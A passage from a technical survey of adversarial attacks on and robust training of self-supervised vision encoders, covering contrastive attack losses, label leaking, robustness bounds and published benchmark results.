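PA-Attack steers towards an average of other images. A contrastive loss uses other images as wrong answers, much as a classification loss uses the incorrect classes. An attacker who maximises this loss tries to make the encoder mistake one image for another. Four groups built attacks on such losses in 2020 and 2021. Some of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's rewritten versions of these attacks change what the attacker computes.

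### Each image as its own class

Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, showed that a contrastive loss is a cross-entropy loss with unusual classes. Take a classifier whose last layer has a weight vector wₖ for each class k, and let f be the network below that layer. Its cross-entropy loss for an input x with label y is

−log [ exp(w_y·f(x)) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·f(x)) ].

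Now take a batch of N unlabelled images and make two views of each, aᵢ and bᵢ. The contrastive loss for the view bᵢ is

−log [ exp(f(aᵢ)·f(bᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(f(aₖ)·f(bᵢ)/τ) ],

where k runs over the N images. Setting wₖ = f(aₖ)/τ turns the second formula into the first, with x = bᵢ and y = i. Each image is a class of its own, the representations of the a-views are the classifier's weights, and the "label" of bᵢ is its position in the batch. Suppose that a batch has three images and that the scaled similarities of b₁ to a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41, exactly as for a classifier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct. The code in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* computes its contrastive loss by calling an ordinary cross-entropy function.

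A trained classifier has fixed weights, but when other images replace the labels, the weights depend on which images are in the batch. Ho and Vasconcelos give this as the reason their attack was weaker than attacks with labels. Their attack reduced accuracy on the downstream task by only 20%.

Replacing labels with other images also puts two pictures of cats in different classes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labelled classes, so each image in a batch of 256 shares its labelled class with about 25 others. An attacker who makes one cat resemble another raises the contrastive loss without bringing the image any closer to misclassification.

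*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds how much these same-class images can add to a contrastive loss. It compares a self-supervised loss with a supervised one that leaves them out of the sum. The self-supervised loss is at least as large, and the difference is at most

log(1 + n·e²/(M − n)),

where M is the number of images in the dataset and n is the size of the largest class. With classes of equal size, the bound is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.07 for a hundred. Image identity is therefore a better substitute for a label when there are many classes. The bound concerns an average over the dataset, though, so any one perturbation may still move an image towards another of its class.

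### Confusing one image with another

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) used this idea in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* to train robust encoders without class labels. Their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), uses an instance-wise attack, which perturbs one image and leaves the others unchanged.

The attacker starts from a view a of an image, with a second view b and a set of other images as negatives. SimCLR's small extra network, the projector, turns the encoder's outputs into vectors. For a perturbed view â, the loss is

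L(â) = −log [ exp(s_b/τ) / (exp(s_b/τ) + Σₙ exp(sₙ/τ)) ],

where s_b is the cosine similarity between the vectors of â and b, and sₙ is the similarity between â and the n-th negative. The update is PGD's, within the ℓ∞ ball around a. Each step lowers the similarity to b and raises the similarity to the negatives. Because b is a different view from a, the gradient is normally non-zero from the start, and the attacker needs neither a random start nor a small shift.

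In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's version, the loss has a single negative, σ(x), and no projector. With one negative, the loss simplifies to

log(1 + exp((sₙ − s_b)/τ)),

which rises whenever sₙ − s_b rises. The signed steps are therefore the same as for sₙ − s_b itself. This is again the label-free counterpart of the margin loss, with σ(x) as a fixed target.

RoCL has no fixed target. Its gradient weights each negative by exp(sₙ/τ), so with τ = 0.1 a negative with similarity 0.6 counts about 20 times as much as one with similarity 0.3. The attack therefore mostly moves the image towards negatives that are already close. The general form allows a sum over many negatives, which would make the rewritten loss match the original again.

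The formula covers RoCL if f includes the projector. But developers discard the projector before they use the encoder, and an attack through the projector can't exploit perturbations that change the encoder's output without changing the projector's output, because they don't affect the loss.

Kim and colleagues state their training objective as a min-max problem, as Mądry and colleagues do, but the loss they minimise has an additional term that treats â as a second matching view alongside b. The attacker maximised only the other term, so Danskin's theorem does not cover the whole update.

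They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10, added linear probes, and attacked the combined classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. With ordinary SimCLR training, accuracy fell from 91.25% to 0.63%. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports similar results for seven self-supervised methods, none of which kept more than 0.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of its PGD settings. Contrastive training alone evidently gives no protection against PGD.

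RoCL had 40.27% robust accuracy and 83.71% clean accuracy. When Kim and colleagues also trained the probe on adversarial examples, which requires labels, robust accuracy rose to 47.69% and clean accuracy fell to 80.43%. Supervised adversarial training gave 44.50% robust accuracy and 81.63% clean accuracy.

They also trained encoders with other attack losses:

| Loss that the attacker maximised | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
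|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Mean squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss works best. But at the radius used in training, it beats mean squared error by only 0.15 points, and mean squared error gives 4.6 points more clean accuracy. An attack that uses mean squared error is essentially untargeted U-PGD, which ignores other images. The negatives in the attack therefore contributed little to robustness at ε = 8/255 in this experiment.

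RoCL's perturbations also transferred to the network with supervised adversarial training, whose accuracy on the altered images fell to 47.25% at ε = 8/255, nearly as low as under a direct PGD attack. But accuracy was 47.42% at twice that radius, so the size of the perturbation cannot explain much of the drop. The cropping and recolouring of the views may account for part of it.

### Perturbing a whole batch

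A batch-wise attack perturbs all the images X = (x₁, …, x_N) of a batch together to maximise one joint loss L̄. The one-step version is

X̂ = clip(X + α·sign(∇_X L̄(f, X))),

and the many-step version repeats this with projection, as in L-PGD. If L̄ is a sum of N losses that each depend on a single image, the gradient for one image does not involve the others, and the attack is just N separate attacks. Perturbing the images together makes a difference only when one image's perturbation can change another image's loss.

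Ho and Vasconcelos create such a dependence by perturbing the weights instead of the input. They keep the view bᵢ clean on the input side and use perturbed copies as the classifier's weights:

maximise over δ₁, …, δ_N: Σᵢ −log [ exp(f(bᵢ + δᵢ)·f(bᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(f(bₖ + δₖ)·f(bᵢ)/τ) ].

The perturbation δₖ appears in the denominator for every image i, so it affects all N terms of the sum.

For example, suppose a batch has two images with representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and τ = 1. With no perturbation, each image has a loss of 0.31. If the attacker rotates the second image's weight vector to (0.6, 0.8), the second image's own loss rises to 0.37, but the first image's loss rises to 0.51 because the perturbed second image is now a more plausible wrong answer for the first. If the attacker also rotates the first image's weight vector to (0.8, 0.6), both losses reach 0.60.

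Write vᵢ for the clean representation f(bᵢ), and p(k|i) for the probability that the loss gives to image k when the input is bᵢ. The gradient of the joint loss with respect to the k-th perturbed representation is

(1/τ)·[ Σᵢ p(k|i)·vᵢ − vₖ ].

The attacker moves image k away from its own clean representation and towards the images that the encoder is most likely to confuse with it. Ho and Vasconcelos mostly take a single FGSM step, which uses the probabilities for the clean batch, so each perturbation depends on the other images but not on their perturbations. With several steps, it would depend on both. When they trained with PGD instead, the encoder was slightly less accurate than with FGSM.

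Petrov and Kwiatkowska's version keeps the perturbed images in every denominator but compares each one with a different view, κ(xᵢ). Ho and Vasconcelos perturb bᵢ and compare the result with bᵢ. If the encoder scales its representations to length 1, the similarity between bᵢ + δᵢ and bᵢ is highest at δᵢ = 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient there. The other images in the batch therefore determine the whole first step and supply the direction that L-BIM lacks.

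The purpose is different too. Ho and Vasconcelos wanted better representations for ordinary images, and they used the attack to produce harder training examples. With a SimCLR encoder and a linear classifier, training at ε = 0.03 changed clean accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | SimCLR | SimCLR with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.27% | 83.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.79% | 55.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.11% | 41.62% |

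The gain on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs, while the other two gains are small but clear. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with batches of 64 images did slightly better than ordinary training with batches of 256, which suggests that harder negatives can partly make up for fewer negatives. None of these figures measures robustness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska later used a batch-wise attack to fine-tune MOCOv2 for robustness.

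### One perturbed view or two

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) presents a method called ACL and compares three ways of adding an attack to SimCLR. In the Adversarial-to-Adversarial variant, the attacker perturbs both views of an image to make their representations as dissimilar as possible, and training then makes the perturbed views' representations more similar. In Adversarial-to-Standard, the attacker perturbs only one view. Dual Stream trains on both the perturbed pair and the clean pair, adding their contrastive losses with equal weight.

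ACL keeps separate batch-normalisation values for clean and perturbed images, because the two produce different statistics inside the network, and shares all the other weights. The encoder is therefore two functions, and the f in the attack's formula is the one that uses the values for perturbed images. With a linear classifier trained on adversarial examples, the Dual Stream encoder had 44.22% robust accuracy using those values and 0.28% using the values for clean images.

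Jiang and colleagues tested ACL mainly as a starting point for supervised adversarial training, in which they updated the whole network with labels. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD:

| Pre-training | Views that the attacker perturbs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR | none | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Adversarial-to-Adversarial | both | 78.68% | 50.12% |
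| Adversarial-to-Standard | one | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual Stream | both, with two clean views kept | 82.19% | 52.82% |

The best variant raises robust accuracy by about 3.5 points over training from scratch. Pre-training helps far more when labels are scarce. In a semi-supervised test with labels for 1% of the training images, Dual Stream pre-training gave 50.67% robust accuracy, compared with 37.75% for the best earlier pre-training method and 30.46% without pre-training.

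In the general form, Dual Stream and Adversarial-to-Adversarial are the same attack, batch-wise L-PGD with SimCLR's loss on two views. They differ only in what the encoder trains on afterwards, yet their robust accuracy differs by 2.7 points. Petrov and Kwiatkowska class Adversarial-to-Standard as instance-wise, which is right if the other images in the loss stay clean. But SimCLR's loss normally sums over every view in the batch, and if that sum includes the perturbed views of other images, Adversarial-to-Standard is batch-wise too.

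### Attacking the uncropped image

RoCL and ACL attack views that random cropping and recolouring have already altered, sometimes heavily, whereas an attacker at test time perturbs the full image. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), Fan, Liu and colleagues therefore leave the two ordinary views clean and add the perturbed original, x + δ, as a third. Their method, AdvCL, also uses a fourth view containing only the image's fine detail. To make it, they take the Fourier transform of the image, remove every component within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, and transform back. They argue that attackers concentrate on the high frequencies that remain. The attacker chooses δ to maximise a contrastive loss over all four views.

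AdvCL also uses pseudo-labels. Fan and colleagues run the images through an existing encoder, cluster the outputs, and treat each image's cluster number as its class. A second attack on each image uses ordinary supervised PGD to maximise the cross-entropy loss against these pseudo-labels.

Fan and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributes on CIFAR-10, using a linear probe and PGD at ε = 8/255. Perturbing both cropped views and keeping the clean ones, as Dual Stream does, gave 43.51% robust accuracy. Perturbing the uncropped image instead gave 50.19%, and adding the high-frequency view raised this only to 50.45%. Without the pseudo-labels, the full method reached 48.89%. Most of the improvement came from the choice of which image to attack. When Kim and colleagues attacked the original image in RoCL, robust accuracy fell from 40.27% to 36.6%, so the benefit may depend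 on keeping two clean views alongside the attacked one.

With the loss that Petrov and Kwiatkowska print, AdvCL is not a batch-wise attack, although they list it as one. The denominator contains only the two ordinary views of each image, so one image's perturbation never enters another image's loss, and the attack splits into N separate attacks. The denominator in Fan and colleagues' loss contains all the views of every image in the batch, including the perturbed ones, which makes the attack joint. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's version also leaves out the attack on pseudo-labels. Both differences are easy to fix within the general form, by extending the sum and adding a second loss.

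### The same encoders under AutoAttack

The original RoCL and ACL figures are hard to compare, because Kim and colleagues mostly kept the encoder fixed and Jiang and colleagues mostly retrained it. Fan and colleagues tested both methods and AdvCL in the same way, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Pre-training | Linear probe, clean | Linear probe, PGD | Linear probe, AutoAttack | After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, AutoAttack |
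|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% | 46.19% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% | 47.88% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 49.27% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 49.77% |

PGD had made the contrastive methods look more robust than they were. AutoAttack lowered RoCL's accuracy by another 11 points and AdvCL's by 8, but the supervised network's by only 2. AdvCL's lead over supervised training shrank from 6 points to less than half a point, and RoCL, which had looked comparable to supervised training, was 14 points behind.

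Fine-tuning the whole network on labeled adversarial examples nearly removed the differences between the three contrastive methods. All three then did better than supervised pre-training, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. The choice between them therefore matters mainly when the encoder stays frozen.

### Adversarial contrastive training since 2023

*Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) addressed the problem Fan and colleagues had noticed with cropped images. Contrastive learning needs strong cropping and recolouring to produce useful representations, but these alterations make the training images unlike the test images, which harms robustness. The paper's method, DynACL, starts with strong alterations and gradually weakens them while shifting weight from the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, DynACL beat the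 best earlier self-supervised result by 8.84 points and was the first self-supervised method to outperform standard supervised adversarial training.

Training time is the other obstacle, since every update requires several extra gradient computations to build the attack. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) reduces it with free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbations and the weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this cut the training time of adversarially trained SimCLR from 934 to 157 minutes and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 from 12.57% to 27.51%.

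Ghofrani and Jamshidi's best result, 30.14% after 97 minutes, came from a method that uses 16 crops of each image and no negative pairs. Its loss is lower when the crops of one image have similar representations and when the representations in a batch spread out in many directions. Other images still affect the loss, but through the spread of the whole batch rather than pairwise comparisons. Ghofrani and Jamshidi report that the method also beats supervised training, but their supervised network kept at most 23.75% accuracy under PGD, about 20 points less than the one Kim and colleagues trained. The 30.14% is also well below AdvCL's figure from 2021.

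Among these methods, the highest robust accuracy comes from *3SAT* (Fang, 2025), a simplified method that halves the training time of earlier self-supervised approaches. It reaches about 66.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 16.19 points above the best previous self-supervised result of 50.60%. Fang also reports a lead of 11.25 points over the best supervised method, taking 55.54% as the supervised record. However, RobustBench lists much higher supervised results, including 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, so 3SAT's lead over that baseline does not extend to supervised training in general.

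After ordinary SimCLR training, Seo (2026) uses clusters of images in place of labels to guide the perturbations, and reports higher attack success than earlier methods. A cluster can contain many images of the same class, so moving an image away from its cluster is more likely to change its class than moving it away from a single image.

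## What an unsupervised attack shows about a classifier

An attack on an encoder succeeds by changing a representation, but the developer of a classifier that uses the encoder cares about how often the classifier makes mistakes. Whether a changed representation causes a mistake depends on the classifier, and attacks differ in how much the attacker has to know about the classifier.

### Three levels of knowledge

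| What the attacker has | Example | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole classifier and the true label | supervised PGD | the classifier gives a wrong answer |
| The whole classifier, no label | PGD against the classifier's own prediction | the prediction changes |
| The encoder only | U-PGD | the representation changes |

An attacker can ignore information, so an attacker in any row can also run the attacks in the rows below it. Targeted U-PGD belongs in the last row, although an attacker may use labels to choose the target image.

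The attacks in the top two rows give the same robust accuracy. When the classifier is right about the clean image, its prediction is the true label, so the two attacks are the same. When it is wrong, the image already counts as an error under either attack.

### Label leaking

Using the true label to generate attacks can even harm training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images, but 86.2% to 88.7% of those altered by FGSM, depending on ε. A similar network, trained and tested with a one-step attack that does not use the true label, had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on altered ones.

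Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A linear classifier with classes y = 1 and y = −1 and the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) shows how it can happen. The gradient with respect to x is a negative multiple of y·w, so FGSM adds −ε·sign(w) to every image of class 1 and ε·sign(w) to every image of class −1. A more flexible network trained on these images can learn to tell the two patterns apart and identify the class without using the original image.

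Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label but incorrectly after a corresponding attack that did not. They re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

Their remedy is to attack the network's most likely class instead of the true one. The perturbation then depends only on the image and the network, so it gives the network no new information about the label. They also suggest using the network's full output on the clean image as the reference. That loss has zero gradient at the clean image, so the attacker would have to start from a shifted copy. Leaking also disappeared when they used attacks with many steps, presumably because their patterns are less predictable.

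Attacking without true labels may not remove every cause of the rise in accuracy. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise when the attack did not use true labels, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. After such training, for some small values of ε, a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

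### One encoder, three attacks

A small example shows what an attacker loses without the classifier. The encoder f(x) = (2x₁, x₂) has two inputs, and the classifier uses only the second entry of the encoder's output. It predicts the positive class when its score, s = f₂ − 0.45, is above zero. The clean input x = (0.5, 0.5) has the representation (1, 0.5) and a score of 0.05. The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1.

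A supervised attacker lowers the score. The score's gradient is (0, 1), so the attack leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂ to 0.4. The score falls to −0.05 and the class flips. An attacker who used the classifier's own prediction instead of the true label would make the same change.

Untargeted U-PGD increases the distance from the clean representation. With squared ℓ2 distance, the loss for a perturbation δ is 4δ₁² + δ₂². At a random start of δ = (0.02, 0.03), the gradient is (0.16, 0.06). Both entries are positive, so the attack raises both inputs until it reaches the ball's corner at δ = (0.1, 0.1). The representation has then moved by √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224, the most possible within the ball. But the score has risen to 0.15, so the classifier is further from a mistake than it was at the start.

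For a targeted attack, let the target be (0.5, 0.2), whose representation is (1, 0.2). The gradient of the squared distance at x is (0, 0.6), and one signed step of size 0.1 lowers x₂ to 0.4.

| Attack | Final input | Change in representation | Score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.05 | positive |
| Supervised | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 | −0.05 | negative |
| Untargeted U-PGD | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.224 | 0.15 | positive |
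| Targeted, towards (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 | −0.05 | negative |

All four corners of the ball give the maximum distance, and the class flips at two of them. Half of all random starts would therefore lead U-PGD to a misclassification. An attacker with the classifier could check the result and start again, but one with only the encoder cannot tell which corners flip the class.

Each of the three attacks follows a gradient of the form Jᵀu, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives and u is a direction in the space of representations. In the supervised attack, u comes from the classifier's weights. In the targeted attack, u points towards the target's representation. In the untargeted attack, u points away from the clean input's representation, so its direction depends on where the attack starts.

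### A bound that works in one direction

The size of the change still tells us something. Suppose that the classifier's score is linear, s(r) = v·r + b for a representation r. Then

s(f(x̂)) − s(f(x)) = v·(f(x̂) − f(x)),

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this difference is at most ‖v‖₂·‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₂ in size. To flip the class, the attacker has to change the score by at least |s(f(x))|. Let D be the largest change in the representation that any perturbation in the ball can cause. If ‖v‖₂·D is smaller than |s(f(x))|, no perturbation in the ball can flip the class.

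A large D does not imply that the prediction can flip. The representation can move a long way, but it may move along the boundary or away from it. In the example, ‖v‖₂ is 1 and D is ε√5, so the bound rules out a flip only when ε is below 0.022, although the classifier is safe for any ε below 0.05.

U-PGD may miss the perturbation that changes the representation most, so the bound cannot guarantee robustness when it relies on U-PGD's result. A small change under U-PGD is only evidence of robustness.

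The same inequality, applied around the target t instead of x, guarantees that a targeted attack succeeds if it gets close enough to the target. The classifier must give the altered input x̂ the same class as t once the distance between f(x̂) and f(t) is less than |s(f(t))|/‖v‖₂. In the example this limit is 0.25, and the single step reduced the distance from 0.3 to 0.2, so the attack succeeds. Untargeted attacks on an encoder have no such guarantee, however far they move the representation.

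Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove the bound for any number of classes. Let w_j be the weight vector of class j and s_j its score, and let y be the class that the classifier predicts for x. The prediction cannot change if D is smaller than

(s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

for every other class j. They also bound the increase in loss. For cross-entropy, the average increase under attack is at most twice the length of the longest weight vector, times the average of D over the images. They call this average the adversarial sensitivity score, and anyone can estimate it from unlabelled images by running an untargeted attack on the encoder.

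They tested both results with linear probes on two encoders that others had trained adversarially with labels, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The downstream tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes).

| Encoder's training data | Task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
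| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition survived the attack on the classifier, as the theorem predicts, but many other images survived too. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, less than a third of the robust images met the condition. The bound on the loss is even looser, at 12 to 55 times the increase Nern and colleagues measured.

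The sensitivity score is more useful for comparing tasks on one encoder. The ImageNet encoder has a score of 1.27 on ImageNet itself. Its robustness carried over to Intel Image, where the score is 2.75, but not to the two tasks with much higher scores. Scores from different encoders are not comparable. The CIFAR-100 encoder has a lower score on CIFAR-10 than the ImageNet encoder does on Intel Image, but its robust accuracy is only half as high.

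The score also doesn't predict robust accuracy after the developer fine-tunes the encoder, because fine-tuning changes f. The ImageNet encoder had 0% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with a linear probe, but 73.9% when Nern and colleagues trained the probe and then fine-tuned the whole network. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10 reduced robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%.

### Clean errors and unstable predictions

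With the whole classifier, one can separate the part of robustness that needs labels from the part that does not. Uesato and colleagues start from the adversarial risk, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong somewhere in the ball. If c(x) is the predicted class, then

adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + share of images for which some x̂ in B(x, ε) has c(x̂) ≠ c(x).

If an image adds to the left-hand side, the classifier is either wrong about the clean image, which adds to the clean risk, or right about it but wrong elsewhere in the ball, so its prediction must change. An image counts twice on the right if the classifier is wrong about the clean image and also changes its prediction within the ball, so the two sides need not be equal.

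The last term, which Uesato and colleagues call the smoothness loss, contains no label and is usually the larger one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of clean images wrong and 54.2% under PGD, so predictions that change inside the ball account for at least 41.5 points of the error under attack. Unlabelled images should therefore be nearly as useful as labelled ones for reducing most of this error.

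Uesato and colleagues tested this with two ways of training on unlabelled images. With online targets, the network learns to keep its output on the attacked image close to its current output on the clean one, measured by KL divergence. With fixed targets, they first train an ordinary classifier on the few labelled images, use it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image, and run supervised adversarial training on those pseudo-labels. UAT++ combines the two methods by adding their losses.

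| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8/255 | 0.01 |
| Labelled images | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Further images | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Robust accuracy, labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Robust accuracy, further images without labels (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Robust accuracy, further images with labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Uesato and colleagues report that the unlabelled images gave 97.6% and 97.9% of the improvement that labelled ones would have given. Those figures match the ratios of the final accuracies, such as 54.1 to 55.5. If the improvement is measured from the accuracy with labelled images only, the share is about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, so the unlabelled images still gave most of the improvement.

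Fixed targets did much better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. The two did similarly on SVHN and when there were few unlabelled images. UAT++ did better than either.

The method worked even when the pseudo-labels were inaccurate. Robust accuracy hardly varied when the classifier that assigned them was wrong on 7% to 23% of images, and even at 48% the method was 6.3 points better than training without unlabelled data. In ordinary training, by contrast, errors in the pseudo-labels reduced accuracy almost one for one. Uesato and colleagues argue that a wrong pseudo-label still teaches the network to give the same answer throughout the ball, which is all that the smoothness loss requires.

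Earlier work studied a simple artificial problem in which the two classes are normal distributions in d dimensions with opposite means. It showed that the number of labelled examples needed to train a robust classifier grows roughly with √d. Uesato and colleagues also prove that one labelled example is enough if there are about √d unlabelled ones as well. The labelled example gives a rough idea of which side each class is on, and the unlabelled ones are used to locate the means.

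All of this assumes that the unlabelled images resemble the labelled ones. Robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6% when Uesato and colleagues took the 32,000 unlabelled images from a web collection instead of CIFAR-10. In a larger experiment with all the CIFAR-10 labels, adding 200,000 web images slightly improved on the best supervised method under the MultiTargeted attack (53.35% compared with 52.58%). Adding 500,000 reduced robust accuracy to 48.99%, probably because more of those images showed unrelated things.

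### A bound for any task on the same images

The smoothness loss depends on a classifier's predictions, so a developer who changes the task has to start again. In *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) derive a bound with the same two parts, but its label-free part depends only on the encoder.

They first explain why ℓ2 distance does not work as a training target. An encoder could lower it by making every representation 100 times smaller, and the next layer could undo this by making its weights 100 times larger. In the linear bound, D would fall, ‖v‖₂ would rise by the same factor, and the classifier would be no more robust. Their encoder therefore outputs a normal distribution p(z|x) instead of a single vector, and they measure the change by KL divergence, which stays the same when the means and standard deviations shrink by the same factor.

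For a downstream model that predicts y from z, they prove

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + (M/√2)·√K,

where K is the average over images of the largest KL divergence between p(z|x) and p(z|x̂) for any x̂ in the ball, and M is the most that the downstream model's loss can be for any z and y.

The bound follows from standard inequalities. If a loss lies between 0 and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most M times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). Because the square root is concave, the average of √(KL/2) over images is at most the square root of the average of KL/2.

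Several assumptions limit what the bound covers:

- Every p(z|x) must give positive probability to the same set of representations. Normal distributions do, but an ordinary encoder with a single output vector does not. If its output moves at all, the KL divergence is infinite.
- The loss must have a maximum. Nguyen and colleagues suggest ensuring this by giving every class a probability of at least exp(−M). With M = 3 and ten classes, this floor is about 0.05, and no class can then have a probability above about 0.55, so the clean loss is never below about 0.6. With C classes, M must be larger than log C.
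- The task must use the same distribution of images as K. "Any task" therefore means any way of labelling those images. Nern and colleagues' ImageNet encoder, with a sensitivity score 40 times higher on Fashion-MNIST than on ImageNet, shows how much can change when the images do.

The bound is also uninformative when K is 2 or more, because the second term is then at least M, which the loss can never exceed anyway. For normal distributions with equal standard deviations, K = 2 corresponds to an attack that moves the mean by two standard deviations. But with M = 3 and K = 0.02, an attack can add at most 0.3 to the average loss. This limits only the average, so it does not identify the images whose class is safe.

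Nguyen and colleagues added K to SimCLR's training loss and used PGD to find the worst perturbations. With a classifier trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 42.56%, compared with 40.27% for RoCL, which attacks the contrastive loss. On CIFAR-100 it was 24.82%, compared with 22.00%. When labels are scarce, their encoder does much better than supervised adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 37.56% compared with 15.26% for 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They tested with PGD. RoCL's robust accuracy was about 11 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so these figures may also be too high.

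### Attacks made from the encoder alone

An untargeted attack can fail completely, as the worked example shows, but in practice this is rare. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compares untargeted attacks with attacks that use the whole system. The paper's untargeted attack runs 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked representation, after subtracting the average representation of many images from both. Every attack had the same total distortion budget, equivalent to changing a typical pixel value by about 2.5 of 255 brightness steps.

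These are the results for a small DINOv2 encoder, with a classifier and a segmentation model trained on top of it:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation, overlap with correct regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Encoder only, summary token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Encoder only, patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Whole classifier | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Whole segmentation model | 40.6% | 9.2% |

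The attack on the patch tokens damages each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task, and it damages classification far more than the segmentation attack does. On a larger DINOv2 encoder, it damaged segmentation slightly more than the segmentation attack did, leaving an overlap of 7.5% instead of 8.9%. An attacker with access to the whole model could have found the same perturbation, so the segmentation attack must not have found the best one.

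Pulfer and colleagues define the attack on the classifier as lowering the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the clean image, so the attack belongs in the middle row of the ranking. For the 96.3% of images that the classifier gets right, the predicted class is also the true class, so using the prediction makes no difference.

The number of classes is probably one reason that knowing the classifier adds so little here. If an attack moved a representation a long way in a random direction, the classifier's prediction would change about half the time with two equally likely classes, but about 95% of the time with twenty.

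The choice of loss also matters. Cosine similarity to a centred representation reaches its minimum, −1, when that representation is reversed. If a linear classifier's scores are zero at the centre, this reversal turns the highest-scoring class into the lowest. Suppose the average representation in the worked example is (1, 0.45), which lies on the boundary between the classes. Subtracting this average from the clean representation gives (0, 0.05). Lowering x₂ to 0.4 reverses this to (0, −0.05), with a cosine similarity of −1, and flips the class. The corner where U-PGD stopped has a cosine similarity of 0.6, so an attacker using this loss would not stay there.

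The same attack also worked on different kinds of systems. It reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from 55.95% to 0.03% on ImageNet classes. Attacking only PaliGemma's image encoder reduced its captioning score from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but a model can get many of those right without seeing the picture.

In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attack video encoders by maximising the sum of three losses: the ℓ1 distance from the clean representation, a contrastive loss that makes each frame resemble other frames instead of itself, and a term that makes neighbouring frames dissimilar. They test the attack on 24 tasks with ε = 8/255.

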